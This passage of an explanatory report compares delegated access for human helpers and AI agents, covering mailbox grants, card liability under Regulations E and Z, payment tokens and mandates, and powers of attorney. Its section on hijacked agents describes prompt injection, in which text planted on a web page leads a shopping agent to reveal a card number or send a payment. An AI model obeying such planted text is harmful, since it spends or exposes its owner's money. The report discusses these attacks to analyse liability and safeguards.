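The comparison with an executive assistant is weaker for reading mail. A human assistant gets permission to open the boss's inbox. In OpenClaw's guide for Microsoft 365, an administrator instead registers an application with permission to read mail, which covers every mailbox in the organization unless the administrator restricts it. The guide tells administrators to create the restriction before the application reads anything, and then check that Exchange refuses a request for a mailbox outside the permitted group.

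Google Workspace has a similar risk. The administrator creates a service account, which is a login for software, and gives it "domain-wide delegation", which lets it impersonate any user in the organization. OpenClaw's software is supposed to impersonate only the AI agent's account, but domain-wide delegation doesn't enforce that limit. The administrator can restrict what the service account may do, such as letting it read mail but not send it, but that doesn't restrict whose mail it reads. Someone who stole the key to a service account with broad permissions could open every mailbox and calendar in the organization, whereas a mistake with an ordinary Gmail delegate exposes one person's mail.

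Even a correctly restricted grant doesn't solve the password-reset problem, because the AI agent can read its boss's inbox at every OpenClaw tier.

Add-ons bring a further risk, because they put third-party code between the AI agent and the mailbox. The *Outlook Delegate Skill* on ClawHub, a registry of OpenClaw add-ons, lets an AI agent sign in as itself and work in a person's Outlook account as a delegate. The registry's own audit marks the add-on "suspicious" and recommends a review before use.

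### What the organization provides

Employers can give AI agents accounts because they already have most of what is needed. An administrator can approve permissions for everyone and disable an account that causes problems. The directory gives each AI agent a name that every Microsoft 365 service recognizes. The organization also has a contract with Microsoft, with licensing terms that depend on who is responsible for the agent. According to Microsoft staff, employees need a license for Agent 365, the company's product for supervising AI agents, when an agent works on their behalf. When it works under its own permissions, its manager or sponsor needs the license instead. Having a sponsor makes it clear whom to call when something goes wrong, but not who pays for it. Someone with a personal email account has no administrator, directory or sponsor, which is one reason consumer services have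 no close equivalent.

Each AI agent's user account takes up an entry in the organization's directory, which has a default maximum of 300,000 entries if the organization has verified its web domain. According to Microsoft's project notes, a company of 100,000 employees could need more than 700,000 accounts if each employee's AI agents ran seven or eight sessions at once and every session had an account. Reusing accounts would be unsafe because permissions left over from one session could pass to the next user. The notes therefore recommend user accounts only for AI agents that work over long periods.

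Microsoft reported in November that organizations had registered more than 50 million AI agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May 2026. The figure doesn't show how many of these agents have their own user accounts or do any work. Microsoft is extending Agent ID to agents built on other companies' platforms, including those of Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, and expects to finish in December. The security company Silverfort, quoted in Security Affairs' *Microsoft fixes Entra ID flaw enabling privilege escalation*, found many organizations already using agent identities, "sometimes at significant scale".

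*Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Silverfort also found that people whose role was meant to cover only AI agents could take over other software identities in the directory, and that Microsoft fixed the flaw on April 9, 2026. Like Datadog's warning about blueprints and Graeber's staged messages, this finding shows what could go wrong, but none of the three is a report of an AI agent harming its employer.

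## Authorized users on payment cards, and purchases by AI agents

A helper with a payment card can spend the owner's money directly. The US has detailed rules on who bears the loss when a card is misused, and under them an owner can lose far more to a helper who overspends than to a thief. Lawyers disagree about how these rules apply to AI agents, and card companies have begun to build their own arrangements.

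### Adding a person to a card account

An authorized user is someone a cardholder adds to a card account. They can spend on the account but do not owe the debt to the issuer (the bank or company that provides the card). The cardholder typically gives the issuer the person's name, address and date of birth, and the issuer sends a card in that person's name. Some issuers give the new card its own number, while others reuse the cardholder's. Some, including American Express, let the cardholder cap spending on each additional card.

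Every purchase appears on the owner's statement. If the cards have separate numbers, the statement can show which card was used for each purchase. The owner can read this record without asking an administrator, unlike the owner of a workplace mailbox. It usually lists only shops, dates and amounts, not the items bought.

The account owner owes the issuer for everything the authorized user buys. The owner and the user may have agreed that the user will repay some of it, but the issuer is not part of that agreement. A joint account holder, unlike an authorized user, also owes the issuer.

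To remove an authorized user, the owner asks the issuer to cancel that person's card. The owner still owes for earlier purchases. If the user had the same card number as the owner, or saved it at online shops, the owner may need a new number to prevent further charges. The owner then has to update every subscription that used the old number, a nuisance similar to changing a shared password.

Some bank accounts have a similar feature. Under Wells Fargo's *Smart Start Banking Digital Experience Addendum* (2026), the account owner creates a separate username and password for an authorized user.

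An AI agent can't complete the application because it has no date of birth, so its owner may instead let it make purchases with the owner's own card, such as one saved in the browser. The law on lending someone a card then applies.

### Credit cards and apparent authority

Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, a credit cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, or the amount spent before the cardholder notified the issuer, if that is less. This limit doesn't apply if the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to do so. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, points out that the issuer has to prove the use was authorized.

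Actual authority is what the owner gave the helper, such as permission to buy a printer for up to $200. Implied authority covers what the task reasonably involves, such as paying the sales tax. The law recognizes apparent authority when the owner's conduct leads others to reasonably believe the helper has permission. A helper can therefore have apparent authority to do something the owner privately forbade.

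For example, in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let the pilot of its leased jet use its aircraft-fuel credit card for flights by the company's own executives. The pilot also charged about $89,000 for flights that outside customers had chartered. A federal appeals court held the company liable because the fuel sellers saw a pilot with a valid card, and nothing about the card or the purchases showed them which flights were permitted.

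An Alabama court had taken a similar view in *Martin v. American Express* (1978). Martin lent a card to a business associate with permission to charge up to $500, and the associate charged about $5,300. The court held that this was not unauthorized use, so the $50 limit didn't protect Martin.

The official commentary on Regulation Z has since adopted the general rule that a cardholder who gives someone a card and permission to use it is liable for that person's charges, even those that exceed the permission. The liability covers charges made before the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

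A cardholder who benefits from the spending can lose the protection too. The Consumer Bankers Association cites *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user. The court refused to treat the disputed charges as unauthorized, even though a third person might have made them.

### Debit cards and furnished access

Regulation E covers debit cards and most other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. Under *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

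This definition leaves out apparent authority, and a helper told to spend $200 has no actual authority to spend $900. Regulation E still doesn't treat the $900 transfer as unauthorized if the consumer "furnished" the helper with the access device, meaning the card, code or other means the consumer can use to start an electronic transfer. The official comment gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, and concludes that the consumer is "fully liable for the transfers".

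The exclusion ends only when the consumer notifies the bank, not just the helper, that the helper's transfers are no longer authorized.

An exception applies when someone obtains access from the consumer through fraud or robbery. If a caller pretends to be from the bank and persuades a customer to read out a security code, the caller's transfers are still unauthorized.

Under these rules, a customer's liability depends more on whether they consented to someone else using the card than on whether they were careless. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), a guide by a specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, explains that writing the PIN on the card doesn't allow a bank to increase the customer's liability. A customer whose card is stolen with the PIN written on it might lose $50, while one who lends the card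 to a trusted friend could lose whatever the friend spends.

### A $200 errand that costs $900

Suppose an owner gives an assistant a card to buy a printer for no more than $200, and the assistant spends $900. With a credit card, the owner owes the issuer $900. With a debit card, $900 leaves the owner's bank account, and the bank doesn't have to restore any of it. The owner can demand the extra $700 from the assistant, but neither the issuer nor the bank has to help.

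If a thief had taken the card and spent $900, the credit card owner would owe at most $50. For debit cards, the loss depends on when the owner reports the theft. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, part of the US government's online copy of its regulations, sets these limits:

- An owner who reports the loss within two business days of learning about it bears at most $50.
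- An owner who takes longer can bear up to $500. Beyond the first $50, this covers only later spending that the bank can show a prompt report would have prevented. If the thief spent the whole $900 on the first day, a report a week later would still cost the owner only $50.
- An owner who doesn't report a theft within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it can lose everything the thief takes from then until the report, again if the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented it.

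The table shows the most an owner could owe under the federal rules, assuming every day is a business day and the owner learns of a theft as soon as it happens.

| What happens | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A helper told to spend $200 spends $900 | $900 | $900 |
| The helper spends $500, the owner tells the issuer or bank that the helper's authority has ended, and the helper spends $400 more | $500 | $500 |
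| A thief spends $900, and the owner reports it within two business days | $50 | $50 |
| A thief spends $100 on the first day and $800 on the fourth, and the owner reports it on the fifth | $50 | $500 |

In practice the gap is often wider. The major card networks promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorized transactions, subject to some exclusions, so victims of theft usually pay nothing. That promise probably doesn't help an owner whose helper overspent, because that spending doesn't count as unauthorized.

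A credit card holder can also dispute a charge for goods that the buyer didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert the law firm Goodwin published in June 2026. If the assistant's $900 printer never arrived, or the wrong model came, the owner could dispute the charge, and the merchant would normally bear the loss. This right doesn't cover a purchase that was simply too expensive, although Goodwin expects some people who regret an AI agent's purchase to describe the problem as a delivery failure.

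### Who pays for an AI agent's mistake

Goodwin and the Consumer Bankers Association differ on who pays when an AI agent spends $900 instead of $200. Goodwin calls the dispute between a user and a bank "largely settled". In its view, users who share their credentials with a human or an AI agent bear the loss, unless they had told the bank that the authority had ended or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association, reporting on a meeting of banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates, finds it "at best, unclear" whether allowing an AI agent to make purchases gives the agent authority under Regulation Z, and has similar doubts about Regulation E.

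The two have different interests because Goodwin advises financial technology companies, while the association's members are the banks that would have to repay customers if these purchases were unauthorized. But their positions are closer than their wording suggests. The association also warns that customers may have to pay for their AI agents' mistakes, and describes an "access device trap" for people who share credentials with an agent.

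One source of doubt is the word "person". Regulation E's exclusion applies when the consumer gives access to a person, which the regulation defines as a human being or an organization. There are at least three ways to read this when an AI agent makes a payment:

- The person is the company that runs the AI agent. The owner gave that company access, so the company is like the co-worker who overspends, and the owner bears the loss.
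- The AI agent is a tool, like a web browser, and the owner started the transfer by using it. The transfer can't be unauthorized because nobody else started it.
- No person started the transfer. The exclusion for helpers then doesn't apply, but the transfer isn't unauthorized either, because the definition requires a person to have started it.

The owner pays under all these readings, so whether software is a person may make little difference when an AI agent simply makes a mistake. That favors Goodwin's answer, but it is still only a reading of the text. *The Next AI Frontier*, an October 2025 briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that courts had yet to apply traditional agency law to autonomous AI systems. The Consumer Bankers Association found that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on purchases by AI agents.

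An owner might have a better argument if the AI agent had its own payment credential. Regulation E defines an access device as something "that may be used by the consumer" to start transfers. If only the AI agent could use the credential, the owner could argue that it wasn't an access device, so the exclusion didn't apply. The company running the agent would then have made a $900 transfer with actual authority for only $200. A bank would no doubt reply that the owner had still provided a "means of access".

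For credit cards, it is unclear whether an AI agent can have apparent authority. The association notes that the standard legal definition of agency assumes that the agent is a person, or a business made up of people, who can owe duties such as loyalty. Goodwin thinks the test in Regulation Z "arguably covers" an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. The *Towers* reasoning seems to support Goodwin, at least when the AI agent uses the owner's browser and saved card, because the shop sees an ordinary purchase and no sign of a $200 limit.

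### When someone hijacks the agent

It is less clear who pays when a criminal is involved, and Goodwin's alert doesn't discuss this. The answer may depend on how the attack works.

Suppose first that a criminal publishes a fake shopping agent and the owner enters card details into it. The criminal has obtained the access device from the owner through fraud, so Regulation E's exception closely fits this case, and the owner has the same protection as a theft victim.

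A criminal could instead use prompt injection on a genuine AI agent. If text planted on a web page leads the agent to reveal the card number, and the criminal then uses it, the purchase again resembles theft, because the owner gave access only to the agent.

The hardest case is when the planted text leads the AI agent to send the payment itself. The criminal never holds the card number or password, so nobody has obtained an access device through fraud. A bank could treat the AI agent as a helper who exceeded the owner's authority, which would leave the owner with the whole loss. The owner could answer that the criminal actually started the transfer and had no authority to do so. The same problem arises when a human assistant pays a false invoice with the owner's card. The owner probably bears that loss, because the assistant had permission to use the card. But an attacker may have controlled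 an AI agent more directly than anyone can control a deceived employee.

Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that many banks can't tell whether an AI agent's activity in an account comes from the user's instructions. One bank executive said it was hard to distinguish an agent the customer had authorized from one that had gained access without permission. This could help customers, since the bank must prove that a transfer was authorized. It also gives banks a reason to keep AI agents out, and Mills reported that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking them.

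An owner who can't recover money from the bank could try to recover it from the company that provides the AI agent. Goodwin considers that dispute unsettled and expects the outcome to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In one of its examples, an AI agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves the traveler one hour to clear customs and recheck bags during a connection. The traveler never mentioned connection times, though most people would think it obvious that the ticket had to be usable.

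*Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a Consumer Bankers Association meeting at which an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear these losses. Making them pay may be difficult. Participants doubted that many people would bring small claims against providers, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group.

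### What banks' terms can change

Some banks' contracts now cover customers' use of AI tools. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarizes terms that took effect on November 24, 2026. If a customer uses an outside AI tool to access an account, the bank may treat the tool's requests as if they came directly from the customer. The customer is responsible for managing the tool's access, and Wells Fargo can restrict or block some tools.

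Under the same update, a customer who lets another person into an account is responsible for what that person does there, including through Wells Fargo's own AI tools. The bank therefore treats a human delegate and an outside AI agent in broadly the same way for losses.

Other banks have made similar changes. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, an article for the Swedish news site Realtid, reported that several of the largest US banks had recently tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. According to the Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), the new terms make customers fully liable when an AI assistant transfers money incorrectly.

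However, Benton explains that a bank can't use an agreement to make customers bear more of an unauthorized transfer than Regulation E allows. If an AI agent misreads an instruction and pays too much, Wells Fargo's term may mostly restate the existing rule. If a criminal hijacks the agent and a court considers the transfer unauthorized, the bank shouldn't be able to escape the $50 and $500 limits on the customer's liability through its terms. The term about treating requests as the customer's own would matter most if a court relied on it to find that the customer had started the transfer, because then the limits wouldn't apply.

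In December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to their customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

### Card tokens for AI agents

Card networks' existing systems are bad at letting a shop and an issuer recognize an AI agent and check what its user allowed, and the networks have worked on this.

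The law firm FBT Gibbons, in an article it prepared with the help of generative AI, explains that card networks sort payments into two types. In one, the cardholder takes part at the moment of purchase. In the other, the merchant charges a stored card later, as with a subscription, and the network wants a code linking the charge to an earlier purchase that the cardholder approved. If an AI agent waits weeks for a price to fall and then buys from a shop its owner has never used, the owner isn't present and there is no earlier purchase to link to.

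Fraud checks can also block purchases by AI agents. Many issuers use EMV 3-D Secure, which can examine up to 150 details of an online purchase, including the buyer's device, location and behavior. An agent running in a data center may show no typing rhythm or screen activity. The issuer then asks for proof that a human is present, such as a code sent by text message, and the purchase fails if the agent can't provide it.

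The main remedy so far is to give the AI agent a card token, a substitute for the card number that the issuer or network can restrict to certain uses. Phone wallets already use such tokens. Mastercard's Agent Tokens link a particular AI agent to a cardholder's account and to a record of what the cardholder authorized. The agent can then pay without handling the real card number, much as an authorized user can have a card with a separate number.

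Visa has gone further in its formal rules. FBT Gibbons found that by April 2026 they covered purchases by AI agents explicitly and required both an identity check and a token, while Mastercard's public transaction rules still didn't mention AI agents. According to Goodwin, any company that lets users buy through an AI agent on Visa's network must:

- register with Visa;
- verify the user's instruction and confirm who gave it;
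- enforce transaction controls that match what the user delegated;
- keep records of the authorization and of each transaction.

Limits on an AI agent's purchases can be more precise than the spending cap on an authorized user's card. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, uses a token that works only at one merchant and for the total of one shopping cart. The AI model never receives the card details. If the owner approves a cart with a $180 printer, the agent can't use that token for a $900 purchase or at another shop.

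Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent presents three signed items to the merchant: proof that the network has approved it, a link to an existing customer profile, and a code tied to the payment details. FBT Gibbons reports that the protocol rejects a purchase beyond the user's limits before the issuer authorizes it. This check would prevent the loss, whereas Regulations E and Z only allocate losses after they occur.

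### Google's signed mandates

A limit on a token can't record everything the owner asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds mandates, which are recorded authorizations that state who may act, for what and for how long. Each mandate has a cryptographic signature. For the printer, the process might go like this:

1. The owner asks for a printer that costs no more than $200 and that the shop will take back. An "Intent Mandate" records these conditions.
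2. The AI agent finds a printer for $180. A "Cart Mandate" records the specific purchase.
3. The owner approves the cart, or the AI agent completes the purchase by itself within the conditions of the Intent Mandate.
4. If the owner later disputes the charge, the parties can compare the two mandates and see whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

A shop that receives these mandates would also find it harder to rely on apparent authority. The fuel sellers in *Towers* couldn't see the pilot's limit, but a shop that accepted a $900 order under a signed $200 limit could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the owner had agreed.

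The record can also count against the owner. Under card network rules, an issuer that refunds a customer can often pass the loss to the merchant's side, unless the merchant proves that the cardholder authorized the purchase. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, this proof is one of the main things merchants lack when an AI agent makes the purchase. If the owner's signed mandate said only "buy a printer", the merchant could use it to help show that a $900 printer was covered.

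FBT Gibbons also expects the signatures to counter prompt injection attacks that would alter the agent's purchasing instructions on the way to the payment system. The signatures can't guarantee that the agent chooses well within those instructions. Planted text could still lead the agent to buy a poor printer for $199, and both mandates would match.

### American Express's purchase protection

Tokens and mandates help show whether an AI agent broke its instructions, but they don't by themselves determine who pays. American Express has offered to pay in some cases through Agent Purchase Protection, which it announced in April 2026 along with tools for companies that build shopping agents. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that relatively few people were shopping through AI agents.

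The conditions appear in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*:

- The card must be a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The AI agent must be registered with the company and use its developer tools.
- American Express must have received the purchase instruction from the agent, with proof that the cardholder approved it.
- The purchase must deviate from that instruction.
- The cardholder must first try to return the purchase, where that is possible.

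If a claim succeeds, American Express covers the full price and other reasonable charges caused by the error. It may reject a claim if the instruction was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. An owner whose agent bought a $900 printer would have a strong claim if the approved instruction was "a printer for no more than $200", but might have none if it was "a really nice printer".

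Where it applies, this reverses the result in the table above. A cardholder whose human assistant spends $900 instead of $200 owes the full $900, but one whose registered AI agent does the same could owe nothing. The terms cover errors by the AI agent and don't mention hijacking. If planted text caused the agent to make a payment, that payment would deviate from the approved instruction and might qualify, but only if American Express accepted that it was an agent error.

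The protection was also not yet available when American Express published these conditions. The company said it would provide it "in the future" and promised full terms and a list of registered agents later. Claims require the agent to be registered, but the technical specifications for registration were still under development. American Express can change the terms or suspend purchases by AI agents at any time.

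### Payments outside the card networks

An owner may have none of these protections if the AI agent pays some other way. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, created the x402 protocol so that software can pay websites automatically in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The payment settles at once, and the protocol gives the buyer no right to reverse it. FBT Gibbons concludes that Regulation E's protection for unauthorized transfers doesn't apply to these payments, while the Consumer Bankers Association says it is still unclear whether the regulation applies to cryptocurrency.

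The association also worries that AI agents looking for the lowest price might choose these routes to avoid card fees. Merchants pay these fees, which help fund refunds and dispute handling. If an owner specifies only what to buy and how much to spend, the agent chooses the payment method, and therefore whether the owner will have the right to dispute the purchase.

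## Powers of attorney and helper access at banks

A payment card lets a helper spend, but a daughter who takes over her father's finances may also have to move his savings, deal with his insurer and sell his car. This usually requires a power of attorney, a document in which an account owner authorizes someone to act in their place. The holder is called an attorney-in-fact and doesn't have to be a lawyer.

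State law governs powers of attorney in the US, and more than half of the states have enacted a version of NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006). NCCUSL, now better known as the Uniform Law Commission, is a group of lawyers that drafts model laws for states to adopt.

Under the Act, a power of attorney takes effect when the owner signs it, unless the owner chooses a later date or event. It normally stays in force if the owner becomes unable to manage their affairs, so the family may not have to ask a court to appoint a guardian. The Act doesn't cover health-care decisions or powers granted on government forms, and some agencies, including Social Security, don't accept ordinary powers of attorney.

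A power of attorney doesn't have to be on paper. Minnesota, for example, expressly allows electronic ones under a law that took effect in August 2026, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Estate Planning Documents Act established*.

### General authority and express grants

The Act includes an optional form on which the owner initials the subjects they want to hand over, such as real estate, taxes or banking. Each subject includes many powers. An owner who initials banking lets the attorney-in-fact withdraw money, open and close accounts, read statements and empty a safe deposit box. The attorney-in-fact can also borrow money, pledge the owner's belongings as security, and apply for and use credit and debit cards. The owner can narrow these powers in a space for special instructions, for example by forbidding loans.

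Some acts require an express grant. Even if the document authorizes the attorney-in-fact to do everything the owner could do, this doesn't include permission to:

- make gifts;
- create, change or end a trust;
- change who receives an account or insurance payout when the owner dies;
- pass the authority on to someone else;
- give up the owner's right to a survivor's pension;
- use powers that the owner holds on behalf of other people, such as those of a trustee.

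NCCUSL singled out these acts because they could use up the owner's property or undo the owner's plans for passing it on at death. Attorneys-in-fact who aren't the owner's spouse, ancestor or descendant face a further limit. Unless the document says otherwise, a friend with permission to make gifts, for example, can't make one to herself or to anyone she is legally obliged to support.

These limits are more detailed than anything Gmail offers, but no software enforces them. A bank processing a $5,000 withdrawal usually can't tell whether the money will pay for a new roof or be given to a nephew.

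An AI agent can't be an attorney-in-fact under the Act, which allows only a "person" (a human being, a company or another legal entity) to hold the authority. An owner could in principle appoint the company that runs the AI agent, and that company would owe the duties of an attorney-in-fact. A human attorney-in-fact would need an express grant to transfer authority to the company. Using an AI agent only as a tool, such as to fill in forms, probably doesn't count as transferring authority, but the Act doesn't address this.

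### Duties and records

The owner can't waive three of an attorney-in-fact's duties. The attorney-in-fact must do what they know the owner would reasonably expect or, if they don't know, act in the owner's best interest. They must also act in good faith and stay within the authority granted.

Other duties apply unless the document changes them. They include loyalty to the owner, ordinary care, avoiding conflicts of interest that would impair the attorney-in-fact's judgment, and keeping a record of every receipt, payment and transaction. All these duties begin only when the person accepts the role, which they can do by starting to act in it.

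The attorney-in-fact, not the bank, keeps this record. They must show it only if a court orders it or if someone entitled to see it, such as the owner, a guardian, or a government agency that protects vulnerable adults, asks for it. They then have 30 days to produce it, or 60 if they explain in writing why they need longer.

If a son suspects that his sister is misusing her power of attorney over their father's money, he can't demand her records himself, but he can ask a court to review her conduct. So can the father's caregiver or a bank that has been asked to accept the power of attorney. The father can have the case dismissed unless the court finds that he is no longer capable of revoking her authority. NCCUSL intended these rules to protect the privacy of owners who can still supervise their helpers, and to let others intervene when an owner can't.

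An attorney-in-fact who breaks the rules must restore the owner's property to the value it would otherwise have had, and repay any legal fees they paid with the owner's money. The power of attorney can excuse honest mistakes in advance, but not dishonesty or reckless indifference. The owner may still recover nothing if the attorney-in-fact has spent the money and has none of their own.

### Why a revoked power of attorney can still work

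The authority ends when the owner dies or revokes it, when the attorney-in-fact resigns, or on any end date in the document. If the two are married, it also ends by default when either files for divorce. It doesn't expire merely because the document is old.

Signing a new power of attorney doesn't cancel an earlier one unless the new document says so. A father who appoints his son after falling out with his daughter may therefore have two attorneys-in-fact, each able to withdraw his savings.

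Revocation also has no effect on people who act in good faith without knowing about it. Suppose the father signs a letter on Monday revoking his daughter's authority:

1. On Tuesday, before the letter arrives, the daughter pays a roofer a $4,000 deposit from his account. The payment binds the father, because she didn't know that her authority had ended.
2. On Wednesday she reads the letter.
3. On Thursday she withdraws $2,000 anyway. She has broken her duty and owes her father the money, but a bank that hasn't heard of the revocation can still rely on the document. The father generally can't make the bank repay him.

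As with a lent credit card, the account owner bears the risk of having made someone appear authorized. Otherwise the bank would have to check with the owner before every transaction, which is impossible when the owner is in a coma or has advanced dementia.

Telling the bank may not protect a customer from loss, because the Act treats a business that works through employees as not knowing a fact if the employee handling the transaction doesn't know it. A father who notified one branch might still bear the loss if a teller at another branch hadn't seen the notice. Other banking law overrides the Act where the two conflict, and electronic transfers have their own federal rule about notifying the bank.

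### When a bank refuses the document

Before drafting the Act, its sponsors surveyed specialists in estate planning and the law of aging. Of the 371 who responded, 63% reported occasional difficulty in getting others to accept a power of attorney, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. These specialists may see more disputes than a typical family does, and the survey dates from 2002. But the problem was common enough that NCCUSL gave banks a reason to accept these documents and a penalty for refusing them.

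The Act encourages banks to accept powers of attorney by protecting them from liability. If a document appears to have been notarized and the bank accepts it in good faith, the bank can treat it as valid without investigating, even if the signature later turns out to be forged or the attorney-in-fact was exceeding their authority. The Act defines good faith as honesty, so a bank can be careless and still have this protection.

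A cautious bank can ask the attorney-in-fact to certify facts under penalty of perjury, such as that the owner is alive and hasn't revoked the power of attorney. It can also ask for an English translation or, if it gives its reason in writing, a lawyer's opinion. The bank has seven business days to accept the power of attorney or ask for one of these, and five more to accept once it receives what it asked for. It can't insist on its own form. Even if the bank meets both deadlines, a daughter who needs to pay her father's nursing home could wait 12 business days, plus the time she takes to get what the bank asked for.

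The bank may refuse if:

- it wouldn't have to carry out the same transaction for the owner;
- the transaction would conflict with federal law;
- it knows that the authority has ended;
- the attorney-in-fact refuses to supply a certification, translation or opinion that it requested;
- it believes in good faith that the document is invalid or doesn't cover the transaction;
- it has reported suspected abuse by the attorney-in-fact to adult protective services, or knows that someone else has.

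If a bank refuses for any other reason, a court can order it to accept the power of attorney and pay the legal costs. This penalty is fairly weak because the family has to sue first, and the bank can defend itself by showing that it honestly doubted the document, even after receiving the certification it asked for.

States have also changed these rules. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) keeps the seven-day deadline, but the Alabama Code's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged power of attorney* gives banks "a reasonable time." West Virginia adopted NCCUSL's narrower alternative. The West Virginia Code's *Liability for refusal to accept acknowledged statutory form power of attorney* penalizes a refusal only if the power of attorney is military or uses the state's own form, so a family whose lawyer wrote a custom document can't use this penalty.

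### Online logins and lighter arrangements

The Act lets an attorney-in-fact make electronic transfers, but it doesn't require a bank to give them a separate online login. Some banks register the attorney-in-fact as a user with their own username, while others deal with them only in a branch, by phone or on paper. Separate logins are technically possible, since Wells Fargo already provides separate usernames for authorized users on one of its accounts.

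An attorney-in-fact who has no separate login may use the owner's password. Although they have legal authority to act, they are then impersonating the owner, so the family can't tell from the bank's log who made a disputed transfer.

Many people need less help than a power of attorney provides, or want it sooner than they can arrange one. Banks offer several alternatives:

- **Joint account.** The helper becomes a co-owner, and can usually withdraw the whole balance. The helper's creditors may be able to claim some of the money, and the helper often inherits it automatically, even if the owner's will divides it among several children.
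- **Convenience signer.** The helper can pay bills and make withdrawals for the owner but doesn't own the money or inherit it. Not every bank or state offers this.
- **Third-party mandate.** This is a British form that tells a bank to accept instructions from a named helper. It ends if the owner loses mental capacity, so it can't replace a power of attorney for someone with worsening dementia.
- **Carer card.** Some British banks provide an additional card for someone who shops for the owner. Starling Bank introduced one in 2020 that draws on a separate pot of money, which the owner tops up.
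- **View-only access.** The helper can check balances and look for suspicious payments but can't move money.
- **Trusted contact.** The owner names someone for the bank to call if it is worried. Generations, a publication of the American Society on Aging, describes this as a way for customers to choose in advance whom the bank should contact in an emergency.

The table shows what each arrangement typically gives the helper, though banks' terms vary.

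| Arrangement | Owns the money | Can spend it | Can see the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power of attorney | No | Yes, within the document | Yes |
| Convenience signer | No | Yes | Usually |
| Third-party mandate | No | Yes, within the mandate | Usually |
| Carer card | No | Only what the owner sets aside | Not the main account |
| View-only access | No | No | Yes |
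| Trusted contact | No | No | No |

The joint account is probably the most familiar of these arrangements, and it gives the helper the most control. An owner who only wants help with the electricity bill may end up sharing ownership of their savings. A carer card limits the possible loss much more firmly, because the bank declines any purchase above the amount the owner has set aside. A power of attorney can state the same limit, but the bank may not check it.

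### How people actually help with banking

Many helpers use none of these arrangements. *Unofficial Proxies* (Latulipe, Dsouza and Cumbers, 2022) surveyed 42 people in Canada about how relatives, friends and neighbors help older adults with banking. Many helpers used online banking, especially those who were older adults themselves. *The Prevalence and Predictors of Digital Proxy Behavior in the United States* (Foong, Zakaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2022 survey, 28% had formal access to the account and 59% knew the person's login.

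Foong and colleagues then ran a much larger survey of 657 US adults, chosen to represent the population. About 49% had ever helped another adult with online financial or medical accounts. For financial accounts, 172 people had some kind of formal access and 89 had only informal access, such as a shared password.

This makes formal access look more common than it did in Canada, but the survey counted anyone with a joint account as having formal access. Some of the 172 may therefore have been co-owners with no separate authority to act as helpers, and some may also have used the other person's password. About 10% of everyone surveyed had logged in with an owner's credentials, and about 7% had used someone's account when the owner wasn't present.

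Foong and colleagues found that people often needed help because the websites and apps were hard to use, rather than because of physical or cognitive limitations. Lawyers often recommend powers of attorney as preparation for incapacity. Someone who understands their finances but can't work the bank's app may see no reason to sign one, especially when sharing a password takes only a minute.

*Beyond the 'Unofficial Proxy'* (Barber, Soubutts et al., 2025) repeated the Canadian study in the UK, where banks have closed many branches, and again found people sharing credentials with their helpers. A survey of 849 adults in *Hidden Heroes*, a report for the UK cash machine network LINK, suggests that one in five adults helps someone else with digital banking. The report concludes that the people who design banking products and regulations largely overlook these helpers.

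In *Designing Behavioural Nudges to Encourage Financial Propriety of Older Adult Proxies*, Havens (2024) blames password sharing on the lack of better ways to give someone access. One proposal is a proxy account, which gives the helper a separate login to the owner's bank account. The bank and the owner can then see which transactions the helper made. The owner can also keep their password private and limit what the helper sees.

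*Proxy Accounts & Behavioural Nudges* describes a study in which 21 people talked through their thoughts while using a realistic prototype of a proxy account. The prototype included nudges, design features meant to encourage helpers to handle the money properly. The Fitzhugh's *Password sharing is common for older adults*, an article by the researchers, reports that all 21 liked the prototype and many asked how to sign up. This suggests that people would want such an account, but a prototype trial can't show whether it would reduce theft or whether busy families would set it up instead of sharing a password.

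### Email, photos and other online accounts

A daughter who manages her father's money may also need his emailed bills or the tax records he stores online. Most states have adopted a version of the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), which sets out when an online service must give such records to an attorney-in-fact. The act covers electronic records but not the property they describe, so it can help her get her father's online bank statements but does not give her authority to move his money.

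The father's instructions may conflict with one another or with the service's terms. The digital assets act ranks them in this order:

1. What he chose in a tool that the service provides for this purpose, as long as he can change that choice at any time. Google's Inactive Account Manager is one such tool.
2. What he wrote in a power of attorney, will or similar document.
3. The service's terms.
4. The default rules in the digital assets act.

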